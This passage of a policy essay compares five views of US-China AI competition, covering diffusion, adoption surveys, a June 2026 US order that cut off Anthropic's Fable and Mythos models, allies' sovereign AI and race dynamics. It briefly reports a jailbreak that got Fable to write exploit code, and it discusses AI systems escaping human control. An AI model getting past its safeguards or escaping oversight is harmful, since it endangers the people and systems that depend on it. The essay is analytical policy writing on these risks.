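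This reply is also mainly about sales to China, but the chips that serve DeepSeek's foreign users are in other countries and often belong to American companies. Washington could keep allowing chip sales to those countries and restrict which models the data centres offer. American cloud companies would lose some business, and users could still run the same open-weight models on their own hardware.

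## Third view: using AI widely matters more than having the best model

The first two views are about keeping America ahead in chips and models. Supporters of the third view think this lead matters less than how many people and firms use AI, and how well they use it. A hospital or a factory can gain a lot from a model that is a year old or that a foreign company built. Supporters think these gains, added up across an economy, decide which countries become powerful.

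### Ding's history of industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the state that gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, is the one that spreads it furthest, even if another state invented it. These technologies can raise productivity in almost every industry, but only after firms have reorganised their work around them, which takes decades. Most theories of how technology makes countries powerful focus instead on invention. They hold that the state that comes first in a new industry collects the profits and pulls ahead of its rivals.

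Japan is one of Ding's cases. In the 1980s it led the world in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* recounts. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did, which Ding explains by the wider use of computers in American firms. A bank or a supermarket chain can do little with a computer until somebody writes the software for its accounts or its stock, and America had a much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists. Ding calls the education and training behind such a workforce "skill infrastructure". Its purpose is to produce many competent engineers, which matters more for diffusion than producing a few brilliant ones. He similarly argues that America overtook Britain a century earlier because of the spread of machine tools and of ordinary mechanical engineers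 who could use them.

Leading in hardware was not enough for Japan, but Americans also invented much of modern computing, so the Japanese case does not show that a country can safely leave invention to others.

Ding's advice to Washington follows from the history. CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* reports that he wants more places to train AI engineers and more help for small and medium-sized firms that want to use AI.

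Ding told The Wire China that he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading technology, though many people who share his premise conclude that China will win because it has more factories and a government that plans for adoption. Part of his evidence is the use of cloud computing, the rented computing through which many firms get their AI. China has strong cloud companies, but ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 issue of Ding's newsletter, puts the share of Chinese businesses that use the cloud at half the American rate. Cloud use is only an indirect measure of AI use, though, and a country could be slow to adopt one and quick to adopt the other.

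### China's plan for adoption

The Chinese government has made adoption the centre of its AI policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus initiative to bring AI into science, industry, public services and government. The council wants smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets without becoming much more productive, because they measure only how widely AI is used.

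China subsidises both the supply of AI and the demand for it, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Beijing pays part of what users spend on models. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, although data centres in those regions were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

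Chan sees China racing to build efficient models as well as to adopt AI, and progress on efficiency helps adoption. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on designs that use only part of the model for each word, and on storing the model's numbers less precisely. Both techniques reduce the computing needed for each answer, so the same chips can serve more users.

China's strength in manufacturing helps it most in putting AI into machines. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies are ahead in driverless cars and have some of the best models for controlling robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to build robots in such numbers. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that the think tank RAND found a similar split when it compared 1,181 AI developers in the two countries. The American developers were more concentrated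 in software, health care, research and cybersecurity, and the Chinese ones in robotics, vehicles, manufacturing and energy. RAND's data cover companies that develop AI, so they do not show how many factories use it.

### The two loops

Luong argues that China's open models and its factories strengthen each other through two feedback loops.

In the first loop, which is digital, a Chinese laboratory publishes an open-weight model, other developers adapt it and publish their versions, and the laboratories build on each other's improvements without paying to train everything from scratch. By the end of 2025, developers had made over 100,000 models by adapting Alibaba's Qwen family. One of them, a small ByteDance model that writes video captions, was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face late that year.

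The second loop is in factories. A manufacturer takes a small open model, trains it further on pictures from its own production line, and uses it to spot faulty parts. Each day's use produces more pictures, so the manufacturer can train a better version and use it for harder tasks. In Luong's example, a factory in Guangdong used AI and high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection. It reduced equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year.

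Small models connect the two loops. The digital loop gives factories good models to start from, and adapting a small one takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a frontier model. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who expect small models to do most of the routine work in AI agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. If the researchers are right, American chip controls will do little to slow this kind of progress, because the controls target the training of frontier models.

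The mechanism is plausible, but Luong has more evidence for the first loop than for the second. A saving of $140,000 a year is modest for a factory. The data also belong to the manufacturer, which has good reason to keep them from competitors, so they may improve only its own model. Some Chinese robot makers do publish training data, but Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's best data were still "fragmented and scattered". Foreign companies can also use the first loop, since a German carmaker can download Qwen and train it on its own production line. If China has a lasting advantage, it would come from having more factories in which to do this.

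China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Japan installed about 44,500, the United States 34,200, South Korea 30,600 and Britain 2,500. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no AI, so these figures are better evidence of where factories could use AI than of where they already do.

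### Which countries use AI most

Surveys of AI use are hard to compare across countries because their respondents and questions differ. The best American source is the Census Bureau, which asks a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers December to May. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now asks about any business function. Because of this change, which the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the jump between the old and new figures can't be read as growth.

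The share of firms using AI understates how many people work with it, because large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, therefore also weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares the business figures with a survey of individuals, many of whom may use a chatbot at work whether or not their employer has adopted one.

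*China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports China's official count of users, which comes from the China Internet Network Information Center. S&P Global (2026) surveyed online adults. Figures for Chinese firms come mostly from consultancies, such as the Accenture study described in *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity* (Zhang, 2025). The software company SAS asked 1,600 decision-makers in several countries, including Britain, the same questions, but it did so in 2024, according to *China leads generative AI adoption while USA tops implementation* (Chambers).

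| Country | Who uses AI | Share | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Firms, in any business function | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| United States | The same, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, November 2025 to January 2026 |
| United States | Individuals, generative AI for work | about 41% | Allen, November 2025 |
| United States | End users, Microsoft estimate | 28.3% | Luong, second half of 2025 |
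| China | End users, Microsoft estimate | 16.3% | Luong, second half of 2025 |
| China | Population, generative AI | over 42% | Cao, December 2025 |
| China | Online adults, generative AI | 89% | S&P Global, 2026 |
| China | Firms, generative AI | 46% | Zhang, July 2025 |
| China, UK, US, Australia | Organisations, generative AI | 83%, 70%, 65%, 63% | Chambers, 2024 |

Estimates of the share of people in China who use AI run from 16 to 89 per cent, partly because they measure different populations. The official figure of 602 million users is a share of everyone in China, including small children, while S&P Global counted only people who are online. Microsoft's figure is the least reliable of the three because its Chinese data is patchy. South Korea, the only American ally in S&P Global's comparison, ranked below China, and Koreans mostly used American chatbots.

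The surveys of firms are worse. SAS found that 65 per cent of American organisations were using generative AI in 2024, but at the beginning of 2025 only about 9 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months. The bureau was still asking its narrower question then, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Consultancies and software companies also tend to survey executives at large firms. In Deloitte and HKU's *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), 44 per cent of the hundred or so executives came from companies with more than 5,000 employees. Accenture's 46 per cent for China and the Census Bureau's 17 to 20 per cent for the United States therefore do not show that Chinese firms are far ahead. Britain's 70 per cent in the SAS survey is probably too high for the same reason.

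SAS found that more Chinese than American organisations used generative AI, but only 19 per cent of the Chinese organisations had fully implemented it, against 24 per cent of the American ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate*. Accenture judged that only 9 per cent of Chinese companies were getting significant value from AI. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) calls chatbot use in China "broad" but "shallow". These findings fit Ding's expectation that China will be slower to turn AI into productivity. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute also doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume, according to the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026). The evidence is too poor to show which country is ahead overall, but it gives little support to the common belief that China is well ahead.

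### If AI does the research

Ding's history covers technologies that could not improve themselves, such as electric motors. AI systems, however, may come to do most of the research that produces the next AI system. The country with the best model could then use it to build a better one sooner, and a lead of a few months might grow too fast for any rival to offset by using older models well. According to tomwong001, in *Recursive self-improvement*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks there is a more than 60 per cent chance that a system able to train its own successor will exist before the end of 2028.

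Ding accepts that self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies, but he expects organisations to remain slow to change. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers tried to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the environment for AI agents and checking their work. If a team of three at a leading AI company had to change this much, Ding argues, a whole economy or army will need far longer. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

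A reader of the newsletter replied that Ding was not taking seriously the possibility of rapid, massive improvement. The objection has some force. OpenAI's experiment is good evidence that ordinary firms will adapt slowly, but AI research could speed up even if only a handful of laboratories adapted, and those laboratories have the most experience with AI. America's lead in models could therefore keep growing while most American firms were still learning to use last year's models.

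Such a lead might bring power before the rest of the economy caught up, depending on what the AI is used for. Millions of people have to change how they work to make a health service more productive, but a government might need only one very capable model and a small team to find weaknesses in another country's software. Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that Anthropic's Mythos found much of Firefox's software already well protected. Even so, his theory is more persuasive about economic growth than about cyberattacks.

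A growing lead would also have to be hard to copy. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one country could dominate only through a breakthrough it could defend, and doubts that there will be one. If China can match each American advance within months, the country that uses AI better may gain more than the one with the best model.

Beijing may not be as indifferent to such a breakthrough as Chan suggests. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that the latest Five-Year Plan treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) and general-purpose large models as separate tracks. More Chinese scientists now see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, although they do not expect the rapid, software-only process that many people in Silicon Valley describe.

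Adoption also needs chips. Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy and technology, used to think China was better placed in the long run, partly because it was working to integrate AI throughout its economy. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), he says he has moved away from that view over the past year, mainly because the gap in compute keeps widening. He estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity and expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Small models in factories can run on modest hardware, but running AI agents in every office takes a great deal of compute.

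The third view is the most encouraging of the five for America's allies, because Britain or Canada can train engineers and help small firms without first building a frontier model. They would still depend on others to supply the models, and the more they built AI into their hospitals and tax offices, the more they would lose if the supply stopped.

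## Fourth view: allies need AI that no other state can switch off

Supporters of this view worry that wide adoption makes countries dependent on foreign AI. They argue that a country whose hospitals, banks and armed forces run on foreign models also needs some AI that it can keep using if a foreign government withdraws those models. European officials had warned of such a withdrawal for some time. Their warning became much more credible in June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models in every country.

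### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are versions of one model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the version for general use, has strong safeguards against such work. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could no longer give any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick required a licence for each such export and threatened criminal and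 civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Customers who used Fable through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic no matter where customers had bought the service.

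Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of named American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". A French engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos, but the French government could not. The letter did not ease access to Fable.

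The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide the next day. Mythos remained harder to get, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. On 5 July, Washington was still deciding which NATO allies could use such models, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

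### The disputed trigger

The government acted after Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A White House official called the controls "a last resort" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Miami Herald, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

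Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test, every model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreigners cut off from Fable could still get from other models anything the jailbreak would have given them. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The company then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also causes harmless programming requests to be refused more often.

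Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations. One is a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A third explanation, from a single-source report, was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) reports that Anthropic says officials never raised this with it.

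The South Korean account is the only one in which an ally's actions contributed to the cut-off. Britain or France could not have avoided it by being a better ally.

### Is using a model an export?

Washington had often used export controls on chips, but it had never enforced them against the use of an AI model. When someone abroad uses Fable, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and only the question and the answer cross the border. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House passed the Remote Access Security Act partly because the department appeared to lack the power to control remote access.

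Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some grounds for concern, but knows of no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreigner.

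The department could reply that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as possessing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under existing rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

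Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later. A victory for Legion would give allies only limited protection, because Congress could pass a law giving the department any power it lacked.

### How allies and customers reacted

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American companies could lose value if they switched access on and off. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

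Macron discussed giving allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was unwilling at that point to give the other G7 countries access. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

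*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from Britain and the EU. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the country's AI capability was now the central question for British defence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Britain, Canada and Australia. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, said Europe's dependence was "something that we have always known, but never really felt". But she doubts that Europe should spend vast sums to close what may be a small gap in capability, and would rather it built smaller, more efficient models.

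Rival developers saw the order as an opportunity to promote their own models. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run itself. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat these launches as responses to Washington. Large models take too long to train for these to have been built in response, so the response must have been mainly in the timing and the marketing. The launches are also weak evidence that customers moved. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) found that even in the United States many more businesses were talking about open models, but businesses can discuss a supplier without switching to it.

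### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article about networks such as the one banks use to send each other payment instructions. Many countries come to rely on the same few hubs because sharing them is convenient. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

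The fullest application of their theory to frontier AI is *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), by Woodward and Rogoyski, who work on cybersecurity and AI at the University of Surrey. It describes the hub as a handful of models and the cloud services that deliver them, which can close faster than most chokepoints in the AI stack. Users can't stockpile a closed model's answers to questions they haven't yet asked, as a chipmaker can stockpile gallium.

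The panopticon effect may apply as well. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A foreign ministry that used Fable would therefore leave a record of its questions with a company subject to American law, even if it never lost access.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the theory predicts that coercion drives countries to look for a way out, and that repeated coercion makes them look more urgently. The reactions at Evian fit this, although Washington had demanded nothing from France and was not trying to coerce it. The United Arab Emirates is a better example of access used as a bargaining tool. It accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a huge AI campus.

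### The AI Diffusion Framework

Allies had already seen the United States try to ration AI by country. President Biden's administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion shortly before he left office in January 2025. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, it sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes could get almost nothing, and all others faced a cap on how much computing power they could import. Some allies were in the capped group and objected.

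The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, saying that it "stifled American innovation", and did not replace it.

For a close ally, the June order was worse than this framework. Under the framework, each country knew in advance which rules applied to it, and the controls on models covered the weights, which ordinary users never receive. Lutnick's first letter contained no tiers or exemptions, so a hospital in Manchester needed the same licence as a company in Moscow. Withdrawing the framework had removed the published rules, but the Commerce Department kept its underlying powers.

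### Why Europe built Galileo

An ally that fears an arbitrary cut-off could ask the United States to promise not to impose another. Woodward and Rogoyski use the history of satellite navigation to show why such a promise may not be enough.

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped doing so in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. European countries, American allies for decades, still paid for their own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Other governments knew that an American president might one day have a strong reason to break any assurance, and that they would then have no remedy.

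Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances are even less credible in AI, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But private ownership could also make assurances more credible, because American AI companies want foreign revenue and will lobby to keep it, whereas the US government does not depend on foreign customers to pay for GPS.

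Galileo gave Europe a more lasting solution than a European frontier model would. A navigation system needs maintenance and new satellites, but its position fixes stay useful even if a rival's are slightly better. A frontier model can fall behind its rivals within months, so Europe would have to keep paying to keep up. The comparison is therefore better evidence that allies will want an alternative than that they can afford one.

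### Could it happen again?

Sceptics can fairly say that the damage in June was small. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, accepts that the order may have been misguided, but argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). Commercial pressure also helped the allies. Both sides wanted a quick settlement, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

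Hedging could also leave allies worse off. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that turns away from American suppliers may come to rely on Chinese ones. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicts that countries that reject American AI will turn mostly to China, as does James Lewis of CEPA. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their best models.

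Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge generalising from a single case. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, and they point to signs that this one is becoming routine. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before the release of advanced models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The OpenAI case is better evidence than the general rule about governments, because it involved a different company and no emergency order.

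The commercial argument may also weaken. The June order hurt Washington partly because Americans lost Fable too. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Companies that know their users' nationality could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and the government would face fewer complaints at home. The same checks would make it easier to exempt allies, so allies' access would depend largely on whether they had secured an exemption beforehand.

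Another objection is that allies need not worry, because capable models will spread whatever governments do. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that controls on models may also fail eventually, but a country could still spend months or years without the best AI before they did. The delay would matter most in cybersecurity. Attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, or open accounts under false identities, while a hospital or power company that obeys the law would lose its best tools for defence.

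They think training a frontier model is beyond almost all allies, so they recommend instead that important users have at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model to fall back on. A government should store the model's weights in its own country, with enough chips to run them, and regularly practise switching to it. Relying on a website to download the weights would be risky, since the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July. With these preparations, a similar cut-off would leave the country with worse AI for a while rather than none.

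An ally that stores a model at home still depends partly on the United States. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run its large Kimi K3 model, and an ally would probably buy them from an American company. But Washington can't withdraw a chip already in a British data centre as easily as it withdrew Fable, and refusing to sell replacements would take much longer to do harm.

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate guarantees of access to the best models, like those that governments use for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier's government breaks the agreement. But in their own account of Galileo, no assurance was ever fully credible. They address this partly through the fallback model, which limits the damage from a broken promise, and partly through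 bargaining power. The United States depends on ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could make a cut-off damaging for the United States too. An ally that controls no such critical supply would have to rely more on its fallback, or negotiate alongside countries that do.

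## Fifth view: the race is more dangerous than losing it

Supporters of the fifth view think competing over AI could do more harm than losing. Supporters of the other four views disagree about how to stay ahead or keep up, but mostly accept that states are competing and have to do well. Those who hold the fifth view make three claims, which need separate evidence: that China is not pursuing the goal American writers ascribe to it, that talk of a race pushes governments and companies into one, and that no country wins if the most powerful systems escape human control.

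### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, made the first claim in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent. Beijing wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports and showed no sign of funding an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

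Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds some evidence from 2026. China's AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the government has not centralized control of the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. Chinese companies also have far less money than American ones. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

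Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" towards it. Transformer considers this wording noncommittal, though ChinaTalk noted that the plan gives AGI a separate track. On balance, the Chinese government does not seem to be spending as if AGI would decide everything. But if American companies slowed down, a Chinese company only months behind could still reach AGI first, even if its government had not made AGI a priority.

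### Whether talk of a race creates one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote earlier with Stephen Cave, distinguishes the story of a race from an actual race and assesses the risks of both, including weaker safety precautions and a greater chance of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

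Companies have used the story of a race with China to seek government money and oppose regulation. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

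There is less evidence that such talk changes what China does. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is one person's remark, and export controls probably matter more to Beijing than slogans do. American companies would also compete fiercely with each other even if nobody mentioned China.

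### Why close rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a race can make AI more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

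Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to overtake if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is large enough. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking.

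The table shows the resulting chance of disaster. A gap of 1 equals the advantage a team would get from abandoning all its precautions.

| Leader's gap (Δ) | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The model partly supports Anthropic's argument that a long lead gives democracies time to be careful. But safety in the model also depends on the enmity between teams, so if withholding chips from China doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before. The lead that matters is also the first team's lead over the second, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the race to AGI is really between American companies. If so, holding China back does not widen that lead, though American companies may be less hostile to each other than to a Chinese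 one.

The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is then one half, compared with two-thirds when both teams know both capabilities. Frontier developers are probably closer to full knowledge, because testers publish scores for frontier models, although a company can keep its best model private.

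Nobody can measure Δ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that teams understand the danger. A team that underestimated it would take fewer precautions, whatever the gap between teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce the danger by building trust, merging their projects or agreeing not to cut precautions to get ahead.

### If nobody stays in control

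In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, whichever one causes it. Supporters of the fifth view think the same is true of real AI, because a system that escaped human control would threaten every country. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Prime Minister Andy Burnham some reason to worry about this in a letter dated 29 November 2026. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

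In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accuses Dario Amodei of forgetting the danger of losing control of AI when he writes about China. In a September essay in favour of pacing, Amodei warned that AI could escape human control, but also that a China with better AI could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that such powerful AI would obey the Chinese government, or the American one. Amodei could reply that nobody knows whether humans will keep control, and that if they do, it will matter a great deal which humans have it. Both dangers could be real, so the two disagree about which is larger.

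Bauschard accepts that democracies need competitive cyber defences and weapons, and he does not want the United States to stop while China continues. But he wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to say which capability they mean, how large the gap would be and how long it would last. A country whose AI scores slightly better on a test still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones.

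A race could also cause a war before anyone builds an uncontrollable system. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that if either government thought the other was about to reach AGI, it might attack the data centres involved. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, which makes the chips that American developers use. Bauschard similarly warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". On this argument, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants might be the most dangerous outcome.

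This argument partly conflicts with the claim that China isn't racing. If Chinese leaders think of AI as a technology like electricity, they have little reason to start a war over who gets the next version first. The danger would be greater if they came to share the American belief that the first country to reach AGI gains lasting power, which is one reason to worry about how Americans talk about AGI.

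### What the Chinese government says

China officially holds that countries should govern AI together. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan that called for global technical standards. Xi Jinping called for shared rules and standards a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In November 2026 he told President Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

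The Chinese government has also promoted open models, which win it goodwill abroad, though it still censors Chinese models' answers about politics. But *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported in July that the government was moving towards requiring the most capable Chinese models to be closed. Chinese leaders feared that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks, much as American officials feared that China would misuse Fable and Mythos.

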